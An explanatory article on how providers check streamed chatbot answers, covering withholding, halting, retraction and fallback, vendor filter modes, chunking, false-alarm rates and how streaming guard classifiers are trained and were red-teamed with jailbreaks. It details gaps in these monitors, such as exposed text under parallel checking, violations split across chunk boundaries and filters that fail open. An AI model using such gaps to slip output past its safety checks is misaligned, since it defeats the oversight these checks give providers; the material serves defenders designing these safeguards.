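# Safety checks on streaming chatbot answers: withholding, halting and retracting text

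## How an answer reaches the screen and where a check can act

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying text while a language model is still generating it. Streaming makes a service feel quick, but it also makes it harder for the provider to keep certain text from users, such as working malware or a recipe for a nerve agent. A safety check has to assess an unfinished answer, and the user may read the harmful text before the check is complete. The provider can hold text back until a check clears it, stop the answer midway, pass the request to another model, or remove text already on the screen, but each option has drawbacks.

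In an invented example, a book club runs a chatbot with one rule, which is that it must not give away the ending of a novel. A member asks what *The Salt Clock* is about, and the model writes: "Marta inherits a lighthouse and a clock that runs slow. She takes it apart and finds letters behind the dial. Her brother, whom everyone believed drowned, wrote them last week." The first two sentences are fine. The third could pass for back-story up to "drowned", but its last four words make it a spoiler.

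### From prompt to screen

The prompt, here the member's question, waits in a queue until the model processes it. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Benchmarking*, a guide for developers, puts the average token at about three quarters of an English word, so the thirty words about Marta come to roughly forty tokens.

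For each new token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software can convert the logits into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and then it picks a token. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A system that always takes the highest logit will write "all", while one that samples, drawing at random according to the probabilities, will write "the" about one time in three. The chosen token joins the prefix, which is the text so far, and the model computes new logits from the longer prefix.

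The server sends the first words of an answer before the rest exists. When "Her brother" reaches the member's screen, the system has not yet generated "wrote them last week". If the system samples, a second run from the same prefix might continue with "taught her to mend clocks", and there would be nothing to object to.

While computing the logits, the model produces many intermediate numbers for each token, called activations. The server normally discards them after use, but a safety check can use them too.

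The server converts the tokens back into text and sends it in small pieces over an open connection, and the app adds each piece to what it already shows. In an example from OpenAI's streaming guide, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", each in a separate message. Streaming is optional in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. By default, the API generates the whole output before returning it in one response.

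### Why services stream

A user of a chatbot waits twice, once for the first word and once for the last. The usual measure of the first wait is time to first token. For the second, NVIDIA adds the generation time, which gives

total wait = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × average time between tokens.

Suppose a model takes half a second to produce its first token and a fiftieth of a second for each one after that. An answer of 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, then takes about 20 seconds to generate, with or without streaming. Streaming lets the user start reading after half a second instead of waiting for the whole answer. The text arrives at nearly 40 words a second, faster than people read.

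Reasoning models complicate this because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their first token may belong to the reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore has a separate measure, time to first answer token, that includes the reasoning. In late November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* gave this wait as 1.95 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant and 145.28 seconds for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. How much holding text back affects users therefore depends a good deal on the model. One extra second for a safety check would lengthen the wait for GPT-5.5 Instant by about half, but a user of Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not notice it.

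### Where a check can act

A check can first act on the prompt, before the model has written anything. It can judge the complete text, and if it blocks the prompt, no part of an answer reaches the user. Providers often do this with a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a prompt or an answer breaks a policy. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of such classifiers. Many deployments use a single guard model to check both, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out, although the prompt arrives whole and a streamed answer arrives in parts.

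A prompt check would not have helped the book club, since the member's question was innocent. In other cases the prompt reveals more than the answer does. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because nobody can understand such an answer without seeing the prompt.

A check can also act while the model is choosing a token. Software can lower an unwanted token's logit so far that the system never picks it. Alternatively, it can run a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more computation. The whole system adds about 1% to computing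 costs. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. Such classifiers need access to the inside of the model, but customers who rent a model through an API generally get little more than text.

Anyone who runs a server between the model and the user can check the text. The server can hold text in a buffer until the check finishes, or send it on while checking it. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers alongside an answer arrive only when the full output is available.

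The app is the last place a check can act, and it can hide or replace text it has displayed but can't remove copies held elsewhere. Akka's *How do you apply a guardrail to a response*, a guide from a company that sells such checks, points out that no protocol recalls text once it has left the server. A program that recorded the stream still has the words. When a classifier stops an answer midway, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text, but whether it disappears from the user's screen depends on how the developer built the app.

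### Refusals by the model and interventions by a classifier

The book club's model might have avoided the spoiler by itself. A company can train a model so that it is likely to answer a question about a plot with a sentence such as "I'd rather not tell you how it ends." The model generates this refusal token by token as ordinary text, in the same loop as any other answer.

An intervention comes from outside the loop that generates the text. A separate classifier scores the prompt or the answer, and the server blocks or ends the answer based on that score, regardless of what the model would have written next. A linear probe is also outside the loop, even though it takes the model's own activations as input.

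A user may see little difference between a classifier's intervention and a refusal the model wrote, but software can tell them apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a scheme in which a classifier's intervention carries the stop reason "refusal", usually with a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal that the model wrote carries no such mark. Input that fails validation, for instance on copyright grounds, produces an error code instead. Developers who count only the marks will therefore miss every refusal in the model's own words, and the error rate will not include the classifier's interventions because they arrive as successful responses.

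Providers use both trained refusals and classifiers because training alone often fails under attack. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) of types they had left out of the classifiers' training. The system refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. OpenAI also combines trained refusals with classifiers, and adds detection after the fact.

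### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier normally returns a score, and the server acts if the score reaches a threshold set by the provider. Suppose the book club's guard gives the spoiler a score of 0.8 and the harmless sentence "The last chapter is only two pages long" a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the guard flags only the spoiler. At 0.5 it also flags the harmless sentence, which is a false alarm. At 0.9 it lets the spoiler through, which is a missed detection. On real traffic the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, so every threshold produces some errors, and the provider can only trade false alarms against missed detections.

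A streaming check also needs a setting for how many harmful tokens it counts before ending an answer. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) scores each token as it appears and ends the answer at the *k*th harmful one. With *k* at 1, a single token wrongly scored as harmful can end a harmless reply. A higher *k* makes this less likely, but the monitor then misses more harmful answers and lets more harmful words reach the screen before it stops the rest.

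Even a small false alarm rate matters, because almost all traffic is harmless. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests break the rules and a classifier with that false alarm rate catches 95% of them. It would stop 950 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones, so four out of five stopped requests would be harmless. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of production traffic. If all of those refusals were false alarms and detection stayed at 95%, it would stop about 500 harmless requests, roughly a third of the total stopped.

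The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a miss would do. A missed spoiler might reduce a member's enjoyment, while the concern with Anthropic's Fable 5 models is large cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the safeguards for these models "intentionally broad" and tells users to expect frequent interventions, even on some legitimate security work.

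### Four responses to a bad verdict

Suppose the guard does flag the third sentence about Marta's brother. What the member sees depends on what the provider does with the verdict.

| Response | What happens | What the member sees |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The server holds each sentence in a buffer and sends it only after the check clears it. | The first two sentences, each slightly late, then a notice that the answer ends here. |
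| Halt | The server sends text at once and ends generation when the score crosses the threshold. | The first two sentences, then "Her brother, whom everyone believed drowned, wrote them" and a notice. |
| Retract | The server sends everything, and the app removes or replaces the text when the verdict arrives. | All three sentences. A moment later, in their place: "This answer is no longer available." |
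| Fall back | The server blocks the third sentence in the buffer and passes the request to another model. | The first two sentences, a notice that another model has taken over, then "Who wrote them, Marta learns only at the end." |

Of the four, only withholding is enough on its own to keep the whole spoiler from the member. It also delays every harmless answer, and the delay grows with the amount of text the check needs. According to Akka, checking text in larger units gives stronger verdicts but delays the first word longer.

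Halting avoids most of that delay but leaves exposed text, meaning violating text that the user receives before the check acts. In the example, the exposed text is the two words "wrote them", which are enough to reveal that the brother is alive. An implementation error can also delay the stop. Sharma and colleagues found one while outside testers were attacking an early version of their classifiers. It had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output, which is three times the length of the entire answer about Marta.

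Retraction suits a check that needs the complete answer. Li and colleagues observe that a provider using such a check either shows harmful text before withdrawing it or makes every user wait for the full answer. Retracting a spoiler does almost nothing once the user has read it. Retraction may do more against two pages of instructions that a user would have to copy down, if nobody has already saved them.

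Unlike the other outcomes, fallback still gives the user an answer, which comes from a second model. It can follow a block at the prompt or a stop midway, and it makes sense only if the second model can handle the request more safely. Anthropic uses less capable models for this; the book club would want one without access to the last chapter. In Anthropic's API, when a streamed answer breaks off midway, the second model continues from the partial text. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of the company's own apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, or the conversation pauses if they have turned automatic switching off. After a false alarm, fallback is the mildest of the four outcomes because the harmless question still gets a reply, though perhaps a weaker one.

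## Holding text back until it has been checked

A provider that checks answers before users see them can collect the whole answer first, or it can check and release the answer one piece at a time. Cloud services and software libraries also offer a faster setting that sends text immediately and checks it in parallel. The choice among these three options determines how long the user waits and how much violating text can reach the screen.

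### Three release rules

Let $v$ be the model's writing speed in characters per second, $n$ the answer's length in characters, $c$ the number of characters the server collects for each check, and $s$ the number of seconds a check takes. All waits below start when the model produces its first token.

Under whole-answer checking, the server collects all $n$ characters, which takes $n/v$ seconds, and then runs one check. The user waits $n/v + s$ seconds and then gets the whole answer at once. If the check recognises the violation, there is no exposed text.

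Under chunked release, the server collects $c$ characters, checks them and sends them on if they pass. The model writes the next chunk in the meantime. The first text appears after $c/v + s$ seconds. A violation that fits inside one chunk never reaches the user if the check catches it. If the violation starts in one chunk and becomes recognisable only in the next, the user has already received the beginning.

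Under parallel checking, the server sends each token immediately and keeps a copy for the check, so the user doesn't wait. Suppose a violation begins $x$ characters into a chunk. The check can't start until the model has written the remaining $c - x$ characters, and the model writes another $vs$ characters while the check runs. The user therefore receives $(c - x) + vs$ characters from the start of the violation, which is at most $c + vs$.

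The earlier example of 1,000 tokens in 20 seconds works out to 4,000 characters, or 200 a second, at four characters per token. We also assume chunks of 1,000 characters and half a second per check.

| Rule | Wait for the first text | Exposed text | Wait in the example | Exposed text in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer checking | $n/v + s$ | none | 20.5 seconds | none |
| Chunked release | $c/v + s$ | whatever part of the violation was in earlier chunks | 5.5 seconds | none if the violation fits in one chunk |
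| Parallel checking | none | up to $c + vs$ | none | up to 1,100 characters |

The model writes those 1,100 characters, or about 200 words, in 5.5 seconds. Someone who reads four words a second would need about 50 seconds to read them. Much of the exposed text is therefore still unread when the check ends the answer, so the app has some chance to remove it before the user reads it.

With chunked release, the user waits only at the start, because people read much more slowly than models write. A chunk of 1,000 characters takes about 47 seconds to read, and the next chunk arrives after five seconds. The initial wait is 5.5 seconds however long the answer is, whereas checking the whole answer first would make the user wait 40.5 seconds for an answer twice as long.

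Smaller chunks shorten the first wait, but they can fill faster than the server can check them. With chunks of 50 characters, the first text appears after 0.75 seconds. The model fills a chunk every quarter of a second, but each check still takes half a second, so the chunks queue up if the server checks them one at a time. Under chunked release, the queue slows the text to 100 characters a second, still several times faster than people read. Under parallel checking, the text doesn't wait for the queue, so when the model finishes after 20 seconds, the user has the whole answer but the server has checked only about half of it. The limit of $c + vs$ holds only if each check finishes by the time the next chunk is full, that is, if $s \le c/v$.

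### Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service offers chunked release, called Default, and parallel checking, called Asynchronous Filter. In Default mode, according to Microsoft's guide *Content streaming*, the service buffers the answer, runs its filters on the buffered text and returns each chunk only if it complies with the customer's policy. The guide doesn't give the chunk size.

Asynchronous Filter has no buffer. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, which is five seconds of output at 200 characters a second. The stream then stops. Microsoft strongly recommends that apps read the filter's messages and act on them, for example by redacting text they have already displayed. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but the commitment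 may not cover text that the filter flags only after it has been sent. In both modes, customers pay for the tokens the model generated before a block.

Microsoft first announced parallel checking on Azure for customers with approval to modify their filters, and a Microsoft page from October 2024 still listed it as a preview for that group. By April 2026 it was generally available to all customers.

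Some developers choose asynchronous filtering simply to get rid of the chunks. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the chat-app toolkit AI SDK, lists Azure's slow, chunky streaming as a fault. It says some users reported fixing this by switching from Default to Asynchronous Filter. A developer who follows this tip may not realise that the chunks came from the safety check. The page also recommends a function that smooths the stream without changing the filter.

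Even in Default mode, unchecked text can get through if the filter fails. In October 2024 Microsoft told developers that if the filtering system was down or too slow, a request would still complete without filtering, which engineers call failing open. The response would then contain an error message, and an app that must never show unchecked text would have to look for that message before displaying anything.

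Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS that gives customers access to models from several companies, offers the same two rules. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls them synchronous and asynchronous mode, and synchronous is the default. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends text immediately and blocks later chunks once it has found something inappropriate. AWS's description doesn't mention a limit like Microsoft's 1,000 characters. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* still listed both modes in June 2026.

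AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters per check for Bedrock agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives the same default for streamed code and describes a case in which it causes problems. Fifteen developers start using a coding assistant at the same time. Each function the assistant writes has about 5,000 characters, so it needs 100 checks, and each check counts three times against the team's quota because three kinds of safeguard are active. Bedrock begins to reject requests, and code stops appearing halfway through a function.

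AWS recommends raising the interval to 1,000 characters, which cuts the 100 checks to five. This also saves money, because AWS charges per 1,000 characters and rounds up. At 200 characters a second, though, filling the first chunk would take five seconds instead of a quarter of a second.

### OpenAI's library and NeMo Guardrails

OpenAI Guardrails is a library that developers build into their apps. By default, it checks the whole answer before releasing any of it. If the developer turns streaming on, the library still checks the prompt first, but then sends the answer immediately and checks it in parallel. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content "may briefly appear" in this mode. As of November 2025, the guide included only these two approaches and no option to release the answer in checked chunks.

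NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks between a model and its users, offers all three rules. With streaming off, it checks the whole answer. With streaming on, the `stream_first` setting selects one of the other two. The default, True, means parallel checking. If the developer sets it to False, users receive each chunk only after it has passed. In October 2026, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gave a default chunk size of 200 tokens, with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk added to each check as context. NVIDIA's "safety-first" example sets `stream_first` to False and uses 300-token chunks. If the model generated 50 tokens a second, users would wait six seconds plus the time for the check before seeing any text.

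NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The test used the default settings, so it compares parallel checking with whole-answer checking. It gives no figure for chunked release, the figure a cautious developer would most want.

NVIDIA's documentation gives two accounts of when text reaches the user if `stream_first` is True. In the configuration guide, the toolkit collects a full chunk and sends it before checking it. In NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, tokens go to the user as the model generates them. The second account is probably right, because GPT-4o is unlikely to have written 200 tokens in the measured 0.55 seconds. If so, a smaller chunk reduces the exposed text under parallel checking but doesn't make the first word appear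 any sooner.

The same article claims that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe partial answers from users, but also warns that objectionable text may already have been sent when a check fails. The claim can only be true when `stream_first` is set to False. The article's example sets it to True, and NVIDIA leaves the developer's app to handle any objectionable text already sent.

The defaults matter because many developers will never change them. On Azure and Bedrock, a developer who turns on streaming gets chunked release unless they also choose parallel checking. In OpenAI's library and NeMo Guardrails, turning on streaming switches the developer directly from whole-answer checking to parallel checking.

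NVIDIA has also fixed how IORails, one of the toolkit's two engines, handles errors in its streaming checks on answers. According to the *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0, current in November 2026 with a small patch, these checks now fail closed, which means that an error in a check no longer counts as a pass.

Developers can also put a check in a gateway, software that passes an app's requests to various models. The gateway Bifrost collects the whole stream and checks it once. LiteLLM, another gateway, can do the same, or it can send everything immediately and check it once at the end. With the second option, the chunk in the formula is as long as the answer, and the user receives every word before the check begins. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes this setting as "detect-and-log, not prevention".

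### The "Hey Jude" stream

Microsoft's guide shows what parallel checking looks like from the app's side. In one sample, a user asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for the lyrics of the Beatles song "Hey Jude" with Asynchronous Filter switched on. Timestamps date the exchange to November 2023, and the guide still included it in April 2026. The server sends these messages in order:

1. **A verdict on the prompt.** The field `prompt_filter_results` rates the question "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A request for song lyrics falls under none of these.
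2. **The text.** The field `content` carries "Hey", then "Jude", then a comma, and so on, one token per message. `finish_reason` is null, which means that the answer is still running. These messages contain no verdict.
3. **A verdict on the answer.** This message has no text. It rates the answer "safe" in the same four categories and gives three positions: `check_offset` 65, `start_offset` 65 and `end_offset` 1056. The last two mark the stretch of text the verdict applies to, while `check_offset` marks the point up to which moderation is complete.
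4. **The block.** `finish_reason` is now `content_filter`. Under `protected_material_text`, the category for known texts such as lyrics, both `detected` and `filtered` are true. The three positions are the same as before.

A closing marker then ends the stream.

Microsoft counts the positions in characters from the start of the prompt. The "Hey Jude" question has 33 characters, but the verdict starts at 65, and the guide doesn't explain the gap. In the guide's other sample, the prompt "What is color?" has 14 characters and the first verdict starts at 44. Both verdicts start about 30 characters after the prompt ends, so 65 is probably where the answer begins. If so, the blocked stretch covers the first 991 characters of the answer, just within the guaranteed 1,000.

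By Microsoft's definition, verdicts such as `filtered: true` apply only to text that the server has already sent. The user had therefore received all 991 characters, or about five seconds of text at 200 characters a second, before the block arrived.

To remove the lyrics, an app has to read the fields carefully. The "safe" verdict in the third message covers exactly the same stretch as the block that follows. An app would have been wrong to treat that verdict as clearance, because `check_offset` was still at 65, which meant moderation of the answer was not complete. In the other sample, the model finishes normally, but the message with `finish_reason` "stop" arrives before the last verdict, so an app that stops reading there could miss a late block. The positions are also too coarse to show which line broke the policy, so the app would have to remove the whole stretch.

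### What gets lost between chunks

Chunked release avoids the late verdict, but each check covers less text than a check of the whole answer. Suppose the book club's server ends a chunk after "Her brother, whom everyone believed drowned", and that chunk passes. The next chunk, "wrote them last week", is harmless on its own, so a check that covers only this chunk passes it too, and the member reads the spoiler.

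If a string of $L$ characters appears at a random place in the text, a chunk boundary splits it with probability $(L-1)/c$, where $c$ is the chunk length in characters and the string is no longer than a chunk. A 16-digit card number has a 1.5% chance of being split with chunks of 1,000 characters, and a 30% chance with chunks of 50.

AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) advises developers not to split words or sentences and to carry over context from the previous chunk. But the sample program in AWS's later advice on code generation cuts finished files every 1,000 characters with no overlap. An AWS secret key has 40 characters, so the cuts would split about one key in 25, and the check might not recognise either half.

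NeMo Guardrails deals with split violations through its context setting. The check on the second chunk covers tokens 151 to 400, although only tokens 201 to 400 are new. Any violation of up to 50 tokens therefore falls entirely within at least one check. In the book club's case, the check would cover the whole sentence, so the system could hold back "wrote them last week" and avoid revealing the ending. This would not fully protect a card number split across the two chunks, because the user would already have the digits from the first.

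To protect the card number, the server could hold back the end of each chunk until the next check, or cut only between sentences. The research system SentGuard keeps a buffer of one sentence. Neither method helps much when harm builds up over a page of individually acceptable sentences. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts, and warns that chunks of 128 tokens may miss violations that cross a boundary. It gives no miss rates for either size.

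The most thorough method is to recheck all the text so far each time a chunk is added, but the total amount of text to check grows quickly. For an answer of 4,000 characters in chunks of 1,000, the checks cover 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 characters, or 10,000 in total. With chunks of 50, the total is 162,000 characters, about forty times the length of the answer.

Masking personal data is even harder, because the service must remove a name or number and keep the rest. The filter described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* can block a whole answer or replace each piece of personal data with a label such as {NAME}. In an AWS example, a user asks for three prominent chief executives and an explanation of what a bank is. The output begins with "{NAME} – CEO of Apple Inc." and two similar lines, followed by the full explanation of banks.

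The server can mask only text that it still holds, so Bedrock doesn't support masking in asynchronous mode, as AWS warns. AWS also advises against giving the filter single words or short phrases, because a string of digits might be a user ID or an encryption key depending on the words around it. Bedrock's default interval of fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so it seems a poor fit for masking unless each check also includes earlier text.

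Holding back an answer's text also doesn't stop data from leaving by another route. For example, if a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, AWS's filter doesn't mask it.

### Which rule suits which use

The delay from checking a whole answer matters little when nobody reads the answer as it appears. For code, AWS recommends checking the finished result before the assistant saves it to a file, much as programmers run a security scan before committing changes rather than after every line. The same is true of an email that a model drafts in the background. Short answers also involve little delay, because a model that writes 200 characters a second finishes a two-sentence reply in about a second. OpenAI recommends its whole-answer mode for work where compliance is critical.

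Chunked release is usually the better compromise for a public chatbot with long answers. Users wait a few seconds at the start but hardly notice the check after that. The service can also mask personal data. Microsoft recommends its Default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any app that can't remove text it has already shown.

Parallel checking makes sense when a paragraph of violating text does little damage. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and OpenAI for low-risk apps where speed matters. With a lag of 1,000 characters, a few crude sentences in a draft story may be tolerable, but a password or a home address is short enough to appear in full before the stream stops. Instructions for a weapon are usually longer, but a user who gets the first 200 words can open a new conversation and ask for the next part,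 so a lag of this size is hard to defend for such material.

The lag can be shorter. A classifier that checks each token in a fiftieth of a second works in chunks of about four characters. By the same formula, it would expose at most eight characters after the violation becomes recognisable. The classifier would then have to assess a sentence before the model has finished writing it.

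## Judging an answer that is not finished

A streaming classifier has only the prefix to go on, but the provider wants to know whether the whole answer will break the policy. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the finished answer and $H$ its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After $t$ tokens, the classifier has to estimate

$$p_t = P(H = 1 \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

When $t = T$, this is ordinary classification of a complete text. At any earlier point, the label depends partly on words the chatbot hasn't generated yet.

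In the book club, "Her brother, whom everyone believed drowned," can continue with "wrote them last week", which gives away the ending, or with "taught her to mend clocks", which doesn't. If the model writes a spoiler in three of ten runs from this prefix, the best possible estimate of the chance of a spoiler is 0.3, and a guard that stops the answer here will be wrong seven times in ten. A guard that waits for "wrote" will nearly always be right, but by then the word may be on the member's screen. Better training can't remove the errors of stopping early, because the prefix doesn't contain enough information to tell which continuation will follow.

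A narrower question is whether the prefix already breaks the policy. The prefix about the brother does not. A guard trained on this question tends to act later than one trained to forecast, but it interrupts fewer answers that would have turned out fine. Published guards differ in which question they are trained on, and some are trained on a mix of both.

A prompt alone doesn't show whether the answer will be harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. About half of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 509 drew a harmful answer from any of the models, and only 18 from all seven. The researchers then trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested how well they ranked harmful answers above harmless ones when given prefixes of increasing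 length. With the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached roughly 85% to 95% of their full-answer score. Much of this early signal probably comes from the opening words, which often show whether the model is refusing or complying. Answers that start well and turn harmful in the last paragraph are harder to judge, and an average over all answers doesn't show how well the classifiers handle them.

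### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

The output classifier in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 predicts at each token how harmful the complete answer will be. Sharma and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a language model and adding a value head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a harm score. The output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, which a separate classifier checks. It can reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, so each new token requires only one further step.

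The training data come from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A model without harmlessness training wrote questions on these topics, with both harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues then varied the texts by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Each complete answer has one label, so nobody has to mark the token where the harm begins.

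Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ -H \log p_t - (1 - H) \log (1 - p_t) \right]$$

The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, which acts as a stabiliser and has weight $\lambda$. The sum runs over every prefix and penalises the classifier when $p_t$ is far from the final label. Training therefore treats every prefix of a harmful answer as harmful, even if it is only the word "The".

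*Predict, Don't React* objects that this marks generic openings as unsafe. The objection is weaker than it seems, because the loss averages over many answers. If a prefix leads to harm in a share $q$ of the training answers that contain it, and the classifier predicts harm with probability $p$, the average loss is $-q \log p - (1 - q) \log(1 - p)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. For the prefix about the brother, that would be 0.3, the correct forecast. But a long prefix usually occurs only once in the data, so its single label is a noisy estimate of $q$, and the classifier has to learn from similar prefixes.

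*Predict, Don't React* introduces StreamGuard, a guard that reduces this noise by sampling. Four models each write four continuations of a training prefix, an existing guard model scores the 16 finished answers, and the average score becomes the target. If five of the 16 get a score of 1 and the rest 0, the target is 0.31. When the team used the highest score as the target instead, StreamGuard caught more harmful answers on time (95.1% instead of 92.6%), but false alarms on harmless answers to alarming-sounding prompts rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

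Sharma and colleagues also had to choose which score to train. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at four successive tokens, and the threshold is 0.6. The classifier misjudged only the second token, but the server would have stopped the answer there, before the later scores could make a difference. The cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far, reflects this. It runs 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, so the loss penalizes the spike at every later token as well.

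The cumulative maximum improved performance, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token sends back a signal for adjusting the model. Sharma and colleagues therefore mixed the two. With $s_t$ as the value head's score at token $t$, they used

$$p_t = (1 - \omega)\, s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

and raised $\omega$ steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

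Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They spent roughly 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports had answers that counted for all ten questions, though nine had them for more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report had them for more than five.

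The version they attacked also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then added more permitted topics and reset the thresholds, which brought false alarms down to about 1.74% of traffic. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by only the 0.38 percentage points mentioned earlier and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers never tried either improved version, so the evidence that these versions resist attacks comes from automated tests. Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, lowered both refusals and the added cost.

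The output classifier provided only part of the protection. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, 14% of attempts succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

### How false alarms add up

A harmless answer has to pass every check, and one false alarm is enough to end it. If each of $n$ checks has an independent chance $f$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

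$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A classifier with a 0.1% false alarm rate per check would wrongly stop about 39% of harmless answers over 500 independent checks ($1 - 0.999^{500}$). To keep that total at 1%, the false alarm rate per check could be no more than about 1 in 50,000.

A classifier's errors on successive checks of the same answer are correlated. The first 200 tokens and the first 201 differ by one token, so a classifier that judges one correctly will usually judge the other correctly too. A harmless answer about preventing overdoses may score high throughout, while one about pruning roses never comes near the threshold. In the extreme case, where an answer triggers either every check or none, 500 checks with a false-positive rate of 0.1% each still wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless answers. If the 500 checks behave like 20 independent ones, they wrongly flag about 2%.

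Some of this correlation comes from the prompt, which stays the same for the whole answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight guard from Astroware AI that scores every token. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens. Harmless answers averaged a score of 0.59 at the first token if the guard went on to flag them and 0.24 if it let them through. The first token carries almost no information about an answer's content, so the guard must have been reacting to the prompt.

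The total false alarm rate therefore has to be measured on complete harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds this way, looking for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system below fixed limits, such as 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on a set of real multi-turn conversations. A limit on the whole answer holds for that kind of traffic no matter how the errors at individual tokens are related.

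Another method is to stop an answer only after two alarms in a row, which engineers call debouncing. If errors were independent, the chance of two false alarms on a given pair of adjacent tokens would be one in a million, and the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless 500-token answer would fall from 39% to 0.05%. Correlation between errors makes the gain much smaller. Suppose that after one false alarm the next token has a 50% chance of another, while the overall rate stays at 0.1% per token. A single-alarm rule would then stop about 22% of harmless answers, and the two-alarm rule about 12%.

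A check that waits for several alarms can also miss violations in short answers. If a member asks whether Marta's brother survives, "Yes" is a complete spoiler. HaloGuard's English version therefore stops an answer at a single token with a score of at least 0.975, or at two consecutive tokens with scores of at least 0.70. Its multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it can never flag an answer of one or two tokens. Lenin and colleagues point out that this gap doesn't show up in ordinary test results because most test sets contain few very short harmful answers.

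### Judging every token

Checking each token is fast enough for most chatbots. HaloGuard took about 22 milliseconds to score a token on one H100, a data-centre chip, and hardly longer to score one token from each of 64 answers at once. Getting labels that mark where the harm begins is harder.

Alibaba's Qwen Team automated this labelling for Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open-weight guard that rates each token safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that starts from complete answers already labelled unsafe or controversial. Several language models write continuations of each prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, a sister model that judges complete text, rates the results. If it rates at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix becomes a candidate. A large language model, instructed not to guess what comes next, then judges the prefix alone. The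 first token to fail both tests marks the boundary. Training treats everything before it as safe and gives everything after it the label of the whole answer.

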